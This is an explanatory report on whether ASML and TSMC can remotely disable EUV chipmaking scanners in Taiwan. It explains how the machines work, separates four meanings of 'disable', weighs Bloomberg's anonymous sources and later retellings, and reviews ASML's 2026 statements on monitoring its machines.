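# Reports that ASML and TSMC can remotely disable EUV lithography machines

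## EUV machines, who runs them, and four ways one could be disabled

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on the most advanced computer chips. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines. Their largest user is TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which makes chips under contract for firms that only design them. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the EUV machines in Taiwan if China invades the island. Nobody has publicly demonstrated shutting one down remotely. How plausible a remote shut-off is and how much it would matter depend partly on what the machine does and how many people outside the building are needed to keep it running.

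### One wafer's passage through a scanner

Engineers call the machine a scanner. A robotic handler places a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that other equipment has coated with a light-sensitive film, on a moving table called the wafer stage. The scanner then prints one layer of the circuit across the wafer, chip by chip. The wafer goes off for baking, developing and etching, then returns to a scanner for another layer. Turning a bare wafer into finished chips can take up to six months and hundreds of steps, according to the *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report.

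Making the light is the violent part. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), against 193 nanometres for the most advanced of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and shorter waves can print smaller features. As ASML describes the process, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin through the machine at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, and a much stronger pulse vaporises the pancake into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The plasma emits the EUV light. All this happens 50,000 times a second, which works out at one droplet every 1.4 millimetres, each of which the laser has to hit twice. A tin atom can lose up to 13 electrons on the way, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. (Published temperatures for the plasma differ a good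 deal: Laser World of Photonics, a trade fair, gives 220,000 degrees Celsius, while ASML's figure is about 500,000 kelvin.)

A bowl-shaped mirror, called the collector, gathers the light. It sits close to a continuous spray of exploding tin, so ASML shields it with a curtain of hydrogen, as Paul van Gerven explains in the Dutch technology press. Glass is opaque at this wavelength and every gas absorbs it strongly, according to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, so the light has to travel through a near-vacuum, and only mirrors can direct it from the collector to the wafer. No single material reflects enough of the light, so the mirrors consist of alternating layers, each a few nanometres thick, whose weak reflections reinforce one another.

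The mirrors direct the light to the mask, a plate that bears the pattern of one layer, and then onto the wafer, shrinking the pattern as they go. The mask and wafer both move on stages during the exposure. Vonk's *ASML innovates with the future in mind*, an article in a Dutch student magazine, lists stages that accelerate ten times faster than a Formula 1 car and still hold position to less than a nanometre. It also lists temperature control to thousandths of a degree and an overlay (how accurately one printed layer lines up with the layer beneath it) of one nanometre, or about five silicon atoms.

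Mechanics alone cannot align the layers this precisely. Instruments in the fab (the chip factory) measure the printed wafers, software calculates the alignment error, and the scanner corrects its settings for the next exposure. ASML writes that its machines could not print the features of advanced chips without its control software. A scanner may fire its laser, move its stages and accept wafers, but still produce only scrap because the layers are misaligned by a few nanometres.

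An EUV machine is fast when everything works. ASML specifies 220 wafers an hour for its current standard model, the NXE:3800E, and chief executive Christophe Fouquet says 230. The specified rate works out to about sixteen seconds and 800,000 tin droplets per wafer.

### Who builds the machines, who uses them, and how many there are

ASML designs and assembles the scanner and services it for as long as it runs, but about 80 percent of the bill of materials comes from outside suppliers. The two most important are German. Carl Zeiss SMT is the sole supplier of the mirrors, collectors and other critical optics, under an exclusive arrangement, and ASML tells its investors that a prolonged loss of Zeiss's production would in effect put ASML out of business. Trumpf builds the carbon dioxide laser that hits the tin. The laser has five amplifier stages, according to TRUMPF's *Flashes of light in a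 vacuum*. For the light source itself, ASML bought Cymer, a specialist company, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. An owner who had to replace a worn collector without ASML's help would have no alternative to Zeiss.

ASML continues to support its machines after installing them. It employs around 10,000 customer support staff, and service and upgrades brought in a quarter of its €32.7 billion in sales in 2025. Its engineers work around the clock, because a stopped machine can cost a customer thousands of euros a minute. ASML keeps spare parts near customers' sites and says that it meets more than 99 percent of parts requests within 24 hours. Customers' own engineers also do some of the troubleshooting and maintenance, and ASML trains them at two centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Taoyuan, Taiwan. ASML also has factories in Taiwan, at Linkou and Tainan. A fair amount of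 the support for Taiwan's scanners is therefore on the island, although the optics and the deepest expertise are elsewhere.

An EUV scanner weighs well over a hundred tonnes. ASML sells relocation to another site as a service, with its own installation engineers and rented tooling. A machine can cost up to €350 million, according to ITdaily's *ASML aims to produce 60 EUV machines in 2026*. The two families are the standard NXE machines and the newer EXE machines, whose optics gather light over a wider angle ("High NA", for high numerical aperture) and so print finer detail. The latest EXE model can process 175 wafers an hour. ASML announced in September 2026 that TSMC intends to use High NA in volume production from 2030, so TSMC's volume production today uses NXE machines.

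ASML sold 48 EUV scanners in 2025, 44 of them NXE. It expected to have capacity for 65 in 2026, around 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*. The best recent figure for scanners in operation is 314 worldwide, with 26 retired and none in mainland China. These numbers are second-hand, from 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal that draws on a document disclosed by foreign media. ASML had supplied a list of its machines after American officials questioned whether one had reached China. Fouquet added that the company knows where every EUV machine is and how it is running. ASML could get that information over a data link or from its engineers on site, so his statement does not imply that it can stop the machines.

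There seems to be no public count for Taiwan, but the sales figures give a rough idea. Customers there accounted for 25.5 percent of ASML's sales in 2025, and for 30 percent in the second quarter of 2026, a rise that TrendForce, a market research firm, links to TSMC's expansion. ASML's largest customer, which it does not name, bought 23.9 percent of everything it sold in 2025. This is almost certainly TSMC. South Korea's share was 25.0 percent, but two large memory makers divide most of that between them, and no other country has a single buyer of that size. (These percentages cover DUV machines and service as well as EUV, so they cannot yield a number of scanners.)

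The EUV machines in Taiwan matter for artificial intelligence because no other machines can replace them in making the most advanced chips. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) notes that TSMC uses EUV to make high-performance chips for Nvidia and Apple, and Nvidia's processors train and run a large share of the world's AI models. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) finds no current alternative to ASML's machines for chips of the five-nanometre generation and below, which include the most advanced AI accelerators. (The nanometre figure is a trade label and no longer measures any part of the chip.) The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has reached seven nanometres with older DUV machines by printing several patterns on the same layer, but this method is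 expensive, hard to scale and prone to defects, and it gets less competitive with each generation. An invader who took Taiwan's fabs in working order would gain machines that China has not been able to buy. If the machines stopped working, the invader would gain much less, and the rest of the world would also lose the chips they make.

### Four meanings of "disable"

Bloomberg's verb covers several quite different acts, and most arguments about the report run them together.

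In a remote shut-off, the method most people picture, someone outside the fab sends a command or a software change that stops the scanner from exposing wafers. This would be quick, but it requires a path into the machine, at least long enough to deliver the command or plant altered software that acts later. ASML supplies software to its customers, and it warns investors in its annual report that malware could pass inadvertently from ASML to customers' systems. A remote shut-off would need such a route, but the route's existence is not evidence that anyone has built a shut-off.

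An expired or withheld licence can disable a machine without anyone sending anything to it. The machine's software checks for a valid authorisation and does not run if it has lapsed. The delay could be days or years, depending on the length of the licence. A government could cause the same result by forbidding ASML to renew it. Such a lock can stop even a machine with no network connection, provided that its designers made it fail-closed, meaning that the machine stops unless someone renews its permission.

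Withdrawing service requires no hidden mechanism. ASML would stop sending engineers, parts, updates and advice, and the scanner would keep working until something wore out or drifted beyond what the people on site could correct. How long that took would depend on the components and on those people's skills. About 95 percent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, but they have had support, so their lifetime is a poor guide to how long a scanner would last without it. To keep its scanners from the early 1990s running, ASML has had to redesign electronics, recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer parts of its own product, because suppliers had dropped components and experienced engineers had retired. An owner cut off from ASML would face similar problems with a far more complicated machine and without the company's archives.

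Local disabling means that people in the fab stop, wipe or damage the scanner by hand. TSMC's staff could do it, and so could ASML's engineers if they were on site. It needs no network connection and no preparation by ASML, and it ranges from an orderly shutdown to ruining optics that only Zeiss can replace. But it depends on people being present, willing and unhindered in the first hours of an invasion, when some might choose to be with their families.

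The table compares the four ways. The entries for the remote shut-off and the licence describe how each mechanism would work if EUV scanners have it.

| Meaning | Who would act | How fast it works | Can it be undone? | Does it need a network connection? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote shut-off | ASML, or TSMC from another site | Seconds to hours once the command arrives | Probably, by whoever sent it; harder if it erased software or harmed hardware | Yes, at least to deliver the command or the altered software |
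| Expired or withheld licence | ASML, or a government that forbids renewal | On the expiry date: days to years | Yes, with a new licence | Not to stop the machine; renewal needs a connection or a file that someone carries in |
| Service withdrawal | ASML and its suppliers, by choice or under government orders | Gradually, probably over weeks to months | Yes, if support returns, with more repair work the longer the gap | No |
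| Local disabling | TSMC or ASML staff in the fab | Minutes to hours | Easily, with difficulty or never, depending on what they did | No |

As the last column implies, someone who seizes a fab and cuts its outside lines blocks any remote command that has not yet arrived. Cutting the lines doesn't replace a missing spare part, and it might prevent a licence from being renewed. The acts can also overlap. For example, if the night shift in Tainan disabled the machines on site on an order from abroad, an anonymous official might well describe that as an ability to disable them remotely.

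### Two separate questions

The Bloomberg report raises the questions of whether anyone can stop the scanners remotely and whether the holder of a scanner could keep it running after someone has disconnected or tampered with it.

Whether a scanner has a built-in shut-off and whether it could keep running after a fab is captured are separate questions, though people often conflate them. A scanner with no shut-off at all could still stop within months if a part that only ASML can supply fails, or if its overlay drifts and nobody on site can correct it. If a shut-off does exist and works, skilled engineers with physical access might later restore the machine. Knowing whether a hidden command exists would therefore settle little about whether a captured fab could stay productive in the long run.

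The second question is also harder to answer for Taiwan than for the case analysts usually discuss, a single machine smuggled into China. Gilli and colleagues argue that possessing a scanner does not provide the maintenance skills, supplier relationships or accumulated experience needed to run one competitively. That seems right for a smuggled machine. But an occupier of Taiwan would find the scanners already installed and tuned, with spare parts nearby and the TSMC engineers who had been running them the week before in the same towns. Much would then depend on whether those engineers stayed and agreed to work.

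## The May 2024 report and its anonymous sources

Nearly all public discussion of a remote shut-off for EUV scanners goes back to one Bloomberg story, published on 21 May 2024, the day after Taiwan inaugurated Lai Ching-te as president. Diederik Baazil, Cagan Koc and Jordan Robertson wrote it with help from four colleagues. TechCentral, a South African news site, carries a licensed copy.

The time stamp on Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) shows that the story dates from 2024, though people often date it to 2025. No news organisation seems to have published a report in 2025 with new sources on the shut-off. Some of the confusion may come from a Dutch book that two of the reporters published that November, *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"). In their introduction, Baazil and Koc (2025) restated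 the claim as something they had discovered themselves, and added a few details.

### Who vouched for what

The reporters had at least four anonymous sources, who did not all vouch for the same things.

| Claim in the 2024 report | Whom the reporters cite |
| --- | --- |
| ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the machines if China invades | "People familiar with the matter" |
| US officials have privately told Dutch and Taiwanese officials that they worry about an attack on Taiwan | Two people |
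| ASML reassured officials that it can disable the machines remotely, when the Dutch government met the company about the threat | Two other people |
| The Netherlands has simulated an invasion to assess the risks | The same two as for ASML's assurance |
| The remote shut-off applies to ASML's EUV machines | Nobody; the reporters state it themselves |
| ASML can force a shut-off as part of regular servicing and updates | "The people" |
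| The machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts | "The people" |

The claim about remote disabling rests mainly on the two people who described ASML's meeting with the Dutch government. The other two described American worries, a diplomatic matter that has no bearing on whether anyone can stop a scanner. "The people" in the last two rows could mean all four sources or only some of them.

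The May 2024 report comes closest to describing a mechanism when it discusses servicing. An EUV machine needs regular servicing and updates, and "as part of that" ASML "can remotely force a shutoff which would act as a kill switch". This could mean that ASML's engineers can already stop a scanner through a service connection, as they might before a repair, or that ASML would hide something in a software update that stops the machine after installation. The Register's *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) takes the second reading. So does TNW's *Chip wars* (2024), which adds that one of the millions of lines in ASML's software may well contain a kill switch, a guess based on the size of the code. Richard Gordon, a former Gartner analyst, told The Register that ASML regularly updates its software remotely and could therefore shut the machines down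 that way. He is probably right, but this establishes only that ASML has remote access to the machines.

The difference between the two readings would matter in an invasion, because an update has to reach each scanner and then run, and a fab under attack is unlikely to install updates. Baazil and Koc report that Taiwan has more than a hundred EUV machines. To stop them all with an update, ASML would need either time or code planted beforehand.

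The claim about spare parts concerns service withdrawal. The sources did not say whether "quickly" meant days or months. Gordon asked why anyone would bother to disable the scanners remotely if they would soon stop on their own. One possible reason is that spare parts already on the island might let an occupier continue production for some weeks, which a remote shut-off would prevent. Gordon also pointed out that a kill switch would not stop Chinese engineers from taking a captured machine apart to copy it.

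Spokespeople for ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments did not answer e-mails. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, a letter to parliament about a later ASML story, the Dutch trade minister Sjoerdsma (2026) wrote that the cabinet does not publicly discuss its contacts with individual companies or other countries. A ministry that follows this rule would decline to comment whether or not a story was true, so the Dutch refusal is little evidence either way.

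### What the reporters left out

Nobody in the story describes a test of the shut-off. The story also leaves out whether ASML or a government would decide to use it, whether ASML could reverse it, for example after a false alarm, and whether engineers on site could reverse it without ASML's consent. Nor does it explain what would happen to a scanner with no outside connection. This is a serious gap, because an invasion could easily cut Taiwan's communications before anyone in the Netherlands had decided to act.

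The largest gap in the report is how TSMC could disable the machines. The opening sentence says both companies have "ways to disable" them, but every later detail about a remote shut-off concerns ASML. The reporters mention that TSMC does some routine maintenance itself under a joint service contract, and that its chairman, Mark Liu, had hinted in an interview that an invader would find the fabs out of order. TSMC might send a command from its headquarters, or its staff might disable the machines on site.

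The reporters gave the Dutch simulations one sentence, without saying who ran them, when, or what they showed, and did not connect them to the shut-off. heise's *In case China invades Taiwan*, an article on a German technology site, supposes that disabling the scanners probably played a role in the simulations. Baazil and Koc later wrote that the kill switch is part of the war simulations of the governments involved. But such an exercise is presumably a planning game, in which players can assume that the shut-off works without anyone trying it on a scanner.

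### How retellings changed the claim

Other outlets retold the story within hours, and several changed it, commonly by misidentifying who had received ASML's assurance. Heise reported that ASML had assured the US government, and Zafar made the same error in the headline *U.S. Assured Of Remote Kill Switch For Advanced Chip Making Machines*. The mistake is understandable because Bloomberg's second sentence is about worried American officials, and its third begins "ASML reassured officials" but mentions only at the end that the Dutch government had met the company. Baazil and Koc confirm in the book that the officials were Dutch civil servants. Goldstein, in *ASML machines can be disabled if China attacks Taiwan, report says*, correctly reported the recipient and the two sources the same day.

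IO+'s *How power politics and morality issues invaded ASML's boardroom* (2024) places the machines in China rather than Taiwan and adds that, according to insiders, the news had reassured Americans. Bloomberg had reported American concern, but not how Washington reacted to ASML's answer. An assurance given directly to the US government would suggest that ASML had an understanding with the country most likely to fight over Taiwan, whereas Bloomberg described the company answering questions from its own government.

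Techzine's *ASML chip machines can be remotely disabled* limits the claim to the newest High-NA models, which cost about €350 million each. The original report covers ASML's whole EUV line, whose machines cost more than €200 million each; ASML had shipped over 200 of them by then. Zafar noted at the time that only Intel had access to High-NA machines, so if Techzine were right, the shut-off would not have applied to any of the scanners then making chips in Taiwan. Photographs may have caused the mix-up, since both TechCentral and South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* illustrate Bloomberg's text with a High-NA machine.

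Evertiq's *ASML* instead overstates Bloomberg's report, claiming that ASML and TSMC will shut down whole factories "from anywhere in the world". Bloomberg's sources spoke only of EUV machines. Stopping those would halt production of the most advanced chips, but a fab contains many other kinds of equipment, and TSMC also makes older chips that don't need EUV. Evertiq also writes that the companies "will" do this, while Bloomberg wrote that they could. Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, an edited reprint, similarly changes "have ways to disable" in the first line to "plans are in place to disable", which is a stronger claim.

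In Data Center Dynamics' *ASML adds remote kill switch to TSMC's EUV machines*, ASML has "installed" a kill switch in a machine, apparently during servicing, and has run the invasion simulations itself. Bloomberg credited the simulations to the Netherlands and described no installation. Some Chinese-language coverage went further still. OECD's *ASML Can Remotely Disable EUV Lithography to Cripple TSMC*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists a headline from 163.com, a Chinese portal, according to which ASML had tested the shut-off. (The entry's own summary, which an AI system wrote, calls the shut-off an "AI-enabled capability". Nothing in Bloomberg's text supports that either.)

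Later coverage also enlarged TSMC's part. NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024) correctly reports that ASML assured Dutch officials, but adds that TSMC gave the same assurances, which Bloomberg had not reported. The South China Morning Post's headline extends the word "remotely" to both companies. Bloomberg News' *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024), published two days after Bloomberg's first story, also does this, summarizing that story as a report that ASML and TSMC could disable the machines remotely. The reporters may have known more about TSMC than they had printed, but it is more likely that an editor shortened a sentence.

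That follow-up is also relevant to Baazil and Koc's claim in the book that a Taiwanese minister later confirmed that the kill switch exists. The minister, Wu Cheng-wen, was answering a lawmaker's question about the Bloomberg story. He said that any machinery linked online, including chip tools, can be stopped remotely. "Confirmed" is too strong a word for this answer, because he was describing networked machines in general.

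### How much the sources could know

The two people who described ASML's meeting with the Dutch government probably either attended it or heard about it from someone who did. The reporters were well placed to find such people. Koc ran Bloomberg's Netherlands bureau from 2022 to 2025 and Baazil was its political correspondent in The Hague, according to Scribe's page for *The Machine and the Microchip* (2027), the English edition of their book, due in January. In the book they say that important revelations always rest on several sources, never from only one side and never without direct knowledge of what happened. They also had sources inside ASML, whom they approached without the company's cooperation. If they held the 2024 story to the same standard, ASML very likely did give the assurance.

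The sources' accounts do not show whether the assurance was correct. Someone in the meeting would know what ASML's representatives said, but few trade officials could judge a claim about a scanner's control software, and the representatives may have been relaying what an engineer had told them. A second witness makes it more certain that the conversation took place, but does not independently confirm what the machine can do.

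ASML had reason to sound confident in that meeting. The Dutch government, at American urging, had already stopped it from selling EUV machines to China and had begun to halt exports of its next most advanced model. US officials had also asked it to cancel some shipments before the newer ban took effect. A government worried about the scanners in Taiwan might have considered further restrictions, perhaps on sales to ASML's biggest EUV customer, and ASML could ease that worry by saying it could switch the machines off. The same claim does ASML little good in public, since a chipmaker that has paid €200 million for a machine will not want to hear that the seller can disable it. The story therefore probably did not come from ASML's press office.

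Governments had a different motive. A kill switch can deter an invasion only if Beijing has heard of it, but it doesn't have to exist as long as Beijing believes it does. heise read the publication as a warning to China, and Baazil and Koc suspect that Wu spoke partly for the same reason. Any American, Dutch or Taiwanese official among the sources would have had a reason to talk whether or not the shut-off works. The leak is therefore weak evidence that it works, though this doesn't show that anybody lied.

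ASML sometimes objects publicly to claims about it. Its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) calls statements in the book "highly inaccurate" and specifically rejects any suggestion that ASML offered to act on a government's behalf or knowingly broke an agreement with one. The statement does not mention the kill switch. This counts slightly in favour of the claim, since ASML might be expected to deny an invented story. But ASML had reasons not to deny even a false story, because it would have embarrassed the Dutch officials it had reassured and signalled to Beijing that the scanners were safe to capture.

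A demonstration would be much better evidence than an assurance, and it need not interrupt any customer's production. With officials watching, ASML could stop a scanner in its own factory from another building, have engineers try to restart it on the spot, and then repeat the test with the network cable unplugged. ASML may have done something like this in private, though the reporters don't mention it. Without a demonstration, the officials had to trust that ASML's representatives knew what the machine would do and that both sides meant the same thing by "disable". The officials were asking about a fab under Chinese occupation, but a representative could truthfully say that ASML can shut the machines down remotely while thinking of a service function that works on a connected scanner with the customer's help.

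## What ASML, TSMC and governments have said on the record

Nobody at ASML or TSMC seems to have said publicly that either company can stop an EUV scanner remotely. Taiwanese minister Wu Cheng-wen came closest among named officials when he told a lawmaker in May 2024 that any machinery connected to the internet can be stopped remotely. Other named speakers have discussed only related subjects, mainly how much the machines depend on outside help and how closely ASML monitors them.

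### Mark Liu on CNN, July 2022

Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, made the earliest of these statements in an interview. CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2022) broadcast it on 31 July 2022, and Taipei Times (2022) reported on it two days later. Bloomberg's report dates the interview to September, and the version in Taipei Times (2024) gives the date as "September last year", which would be 2023. CNN may have rerun the interview, or Bloomberg may have got the date wrong.

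The earlier date, almost two years before the kill-switch story, helps explain what Liu was responding to. Russia had invaded Ukraine five months before, and Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, was about to visit Taiwan. In June a senior Chinese government economist had said that China should seize TSMC if the West ever imposed Russian-style sanctions on it, according to TechSpot's *TSMC chairman says nobody can control TSMC by force*.

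Zakaria asked whether TSMC's importance protects Taiwan or tempts Beijing to take the company. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," Liu replied. An invasion would make the factory "non-operable", because it depends on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for everything "from materials to chemicals to spare parts to engineering software diagnosis". (CNN's rush transcript has "real time correction", but van Gerven, in *TSMC chairman*, and The Register both give "connection", which makes more sense.)

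Bloomberg's quotation stops at "non-operable" and omits the reason Liu gave next, so he appears to be hinting that somebody will disable the machines. In the full answer, he is describing service withdrawal, in which the invader stops the factory by cutting it off from its suppliers and nobody needs to send a command. He was talking about the whole fab, and in this answer he mentioned neither ASML nor EUV.

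"Real-time" can hardly be literally true of chemicals and spare parts, since a fab can keep them in stock, and Liu did not estimate how long production would last without deliveries. "Engineering software diagnosis" is the only item on his list relevant to a remote shut-off, and it seems to mean that outside specialists examine TSMC's equipment over a data link. Liu therefore put TSMC on record as saying that its fabs need outside help, some of it probably online, but he took no position on whether a remote switch exists.

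### Replies to the kill-switch story, May 2024

ASML refused to discuss a "kill switch" with Bloomberg or The Register, and declined to comment to TNW. It did confirm to The Register that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance to keep running, but did not say how long a scanner would run without it. The need for maintenance was not new information, since ASML's service business is publicly known and, as The Register notes, most machinery in a chip plant also needs a lot of maintenance.

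TNW also quoted ASML's website, where the company writes that its software "steers and controls" its lithography systems. That would be true whether or not the software accepts commands from outside the fab. ASML also said, according to Bloomberg's text in Taipei Times, that it cannot access its customers' proprietary data, which presumably means chip designs and production recipes. This does not rule out access to the scanner's own controls.

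Some outlets presented the anonymously sourced claim as ASML's public position. Evertiq ran the headline "ASML: we can disable our machines remotely", and heise wrote "This is what ASML claims." According to Bloomberg's sources, ASML made the claim in a private meeting with officials.

Wu did not explain whether TSMC's scanners are online in a way that would allow remote control, who could stop them, or whether either company had told him anything about a shut-off. His answer is also too broad as a general statement about networks, because engineers can connect a machine so that it sends data but accepts no commands.

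American officials have spoken on the record about the stakes. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, told a congressional committee that it would be "absolutely devastating" if China seized TSMC, because the United States bought 92 percent of its leading-edge chips from the company in Taiwan. In the remarks The Register quotes, she declined to discuss whether or how an invasion might happen and did not mention disabling anything. No Chinese official seems to have commented publicly on the shut-off, although Chinese news sites picked up the story. Beijing's silence is hard to interpret, since dismissing the shut-off might make it sound worried and acknowledging it would strengthen the deterrent.

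### The 2026 dispute over a machine in China

ASML said far more in 2026, when it had to defend itself against an accusation. In a series of meetings, Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, told the company's leaders he was concerned that an EUV scanner might have reached China, where ASML has never had permission to sell one. Hawkins and Leonard made the dispute public on 19 June in *US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool*. Their account of the meetings comes from anonymous people familiar with the talks. Lutnick's department did not answer when they asked whether it had any evidence.

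ASML had gone into "crisis mode" by then, some of these people said. After a meeting with Lutnick in April, the company wrote a paper for officials in Washington, headed "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". The paper is the source of the worldwide count of 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 decommissioned. ASML also wrote that it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity" in its EUV machines. It added that customers cannot remove, transport or relocate a machine without ASML's involvement, because doing so requires specialised handling.

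Chief executive Christophe Fouquet made much the same case in an early May interview with TechCrunch, *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*. "All the tools we have shipped, we know where they are," he said. He said each machine is either with a customer, where ASML tracks it, or has been dismantled and returned to ASML. He added that ASML denies its staff in China access to EUV technology, documents and training, so none of them are trained on the machines. *The US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China* (Loizos, 2026) places the interview well before the story broke. But Lutnick had met ASML in April, so Fouquet may well have had the accusation in mind.

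On the day of the Bloomberg report, ASML said it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or "any component, module or equipment specially designed to be used" in one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). It sent the same denial to Tom's Hardware and complained that earlier rumours about its compliance were inaccurate and had damaged its reputation (*ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*).

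Several senior US officials, again anonymous, told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had sent China both equipment for transporting EUV machines and components that could work in them. They would not show the evidence or say whether they had seen any of a complete machine. Read literally, their claim about components is compatible with ASML's denial, which covered parts *specially designed* for EUV machines. A part that fits both EUV and DUV machines could work in an EUV scanner without being specially designed for one.

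The idea of a smuggled scanner met with disbelief, and some ridicule, in the industry. Howard Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, points out that a scanner weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in the holds of huge cargo planes and needs extensive installation and calibration. US officials had also aired such suspicions before without producing evidence, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. At the end of July there was still no public evidence, as Gilli and colleagues noted. (A Chinese laboratory has reportedly built an EUV prototype with the help of former ASML engineers, but that is a different claim from possessing one of ASML's own machines.)

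If evidence emerged that an EUV scanner was running in China, it would bear directly on the remote shut-off. It would mean that someone had kept the machine working without ASML's open support, and that ASML had either failed to notice or failed to stop it.

The Dutch government has said little about the allegations. Trade minister Sjoerdsma told reporters on 19 June that it had taken no action over them, that any investigation would be a matter for customs, and that the export system was "incredibly robust". On 10 July, Sjoerdsma replied to eight written questions from Hoogeveen, a member of parliament for the JA21 party, and wrote that the authorities saw no cause for enforcement at that moment. This does not amount to an assurance that no machine is in China. The minister did not say, when asked, whether the cabinet had known of the accusation beforehand or whether Washington had shared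 any evidence, and declined to assess ASML's own statements. None of the questions concerned tracking or shutting down scanners, so the minister's silence on those subjects is not evidence either way.

### Monitoring a scanner and stopping one

ASML's statements in 2026 are good evidence that it monitors its EUV scanners. It made the claim to a government already suspicious of it, in a dispute where a falsehood could have seriously harmed the company, and Fouquet said on the record that ASML tracks the machines. TechSpot fairly describes the machines as effectively remaining under ASML's "oversight" throughout their working lives.

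ASML's ability to monitor a scanner remotely doesn't show that it can also shut one down. Monitoring requires the scanner to send data to ASML, while a remote shut-off requires a message to the scanner and software there that acts on it. Similarly, an electricity company may be able to read a household's meter remotely but still have to send someone to cut off the supply, because only some meters have a remote switch. Monitoring does make a remote shut-off somewhat more plausible, because it shows that some kind of data link exists.

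The link may carry a lot of data. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in chip lithography, writes that ASML's DUV immersion scanners generate machine data that even the fabs running them cannot see, and that ASML uses these data to improve its machines. If this is also true of EUV scanners, ASML knows things about a machine's condition that its owner does not, and the owner might find it difficult to rule out a hidden shut-off. Tom's Hardware probably goes too far in writing that the scanners "continuously communicate" with ASML. The words Bloomberg quotes from the document do not require continuous communication, because ASML would still notice if a scanner that reported once a day stopped reporting.

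Loss of connectivity is the most interesting item on ASML's list because it implies that the scanners are normally connected. An alarm for a missing connection would be useless if the connection were usually missing. The item also suggests, more weakly, that a scanner keeps working when the connection fails. If every disconnected machine stopped at once, ASML would have less reason to list "interruption" and "loss of connectivity" separately. Customers would also be unlikely to accept a machine that stops whenever its connection to the Netherlands fails, because idle time is expensive.

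ASML's wording suggests that its EUV machines are fail-open, meaning they keep working if they lose contact with the company. But ASML could use the same words to describe its monitoring of a machine that runs offline for some weeks and then will not start without a new authorisation.

The alarm would be much more useful against smuggling than in a war. If one scanner lost contact in peacetime, ASML could call the customer and send an engineer to check. In an invasion, damage to Taiwan's communications could cut off all the island's scanners at once. ASML could not tell whether a machine had been captured, wrecked or left without power, and by then it would probably have no way to send a shut-off command.

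ASML's other assurance is that customers cannot move a scanner without its help. This matters little in Taiwan, because an occupier would want to use the machines where they are. ASML says scanners are hard to move because they need specialised handling and, at least in the quoted passage, does not mention a software lock. ASML has to rely on its records of what came back to account for the 26 decommissioned machines, because a dismantled scanner sends no data.

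In the published accounts of the dispute, ASML never mentions a shut-off, though doing so would have helped its case. It could have told Lutnick that a scanner outside its network stops working, or that it would disable any machine that turned up in the wrong place. Instead, it argued that it would notice a missing machine and that the machines need constant upkeep from its own employees. This is some evidence against a shut-off, especially an automatic one that needs no command.

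It is far from conclusive, though, because Bloomberg published only a few lines of the document and ASML may have told Lutnick more in private. A shut-off would also not have calmed fears of copying.

### Why officials might hint and ASML keep quiet

An invader who expects to capture working fabs has one more reason to attack, so anyone who wants to protect Taiwan has a motive to suggest that the fabs would not work after an invasion. A 2022 US Army War College paper, which The Register mentions, went further and proposed that Taiwan deter China by planning to destroy all of its own chipmaking capacity if invaded.

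A remote shut-off would be a milder form of the same threat. It would spare the buildings, and ASML might be able to reverse it if the invasion failed. But a shut-off that is easier to reverse is a weaker deterrent, because Beijing could bet that ASML would switch the machines back on after a Chinese victory, under pressure from customers desperate for chips. For the threat to work, Beijing would also have to believe that someone would give the order in time, despite the risk to the world's supply of advanced chips.

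Liu's version of the threat avoids that difficulty because the factory would stop once its suppliers were gone, without anyone having to decide to stop it. He was open about the deterrent effect, telling CNN that China made up about 10 percent of TSMC's business and that an interruption would suddenly deprive the country of its most advanced components, "so people will think twice on this".

Such a prospect may not be much of a deterrent. Liu himself said that chips would probably not be the most important concern in a war, and a government willing to fight over sovereignty might accept the loss of the fabs. Hinting at a switch also has drawbacks. A forewarned invader can stockpile parts, recruit engineers and plan to cut the data lines early. Beijing would also have less reason to spare the fabs from bombardment if it decides that it could never use them.

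ASML has little to gain from saying its EUV scanners can be disabled remotely. It expected about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, where it sells DUV machines but no EUV ones. If it confirmed the capability, Chinese chipmakers would want to know whether their DUV scanners had it too, and would have another reason to buy from domestic toolmakers as soon as they could.

American legislators would be just as interested. According to @lithos_graphein, the Senate's defence bill now includes a measure that would ban the sale of immersion scanners to China and cut off servicing for the estimated 350 already there. Legislators willing to stop ASML from repairing its customers' machines might well press it to switch them off if they knew it could.

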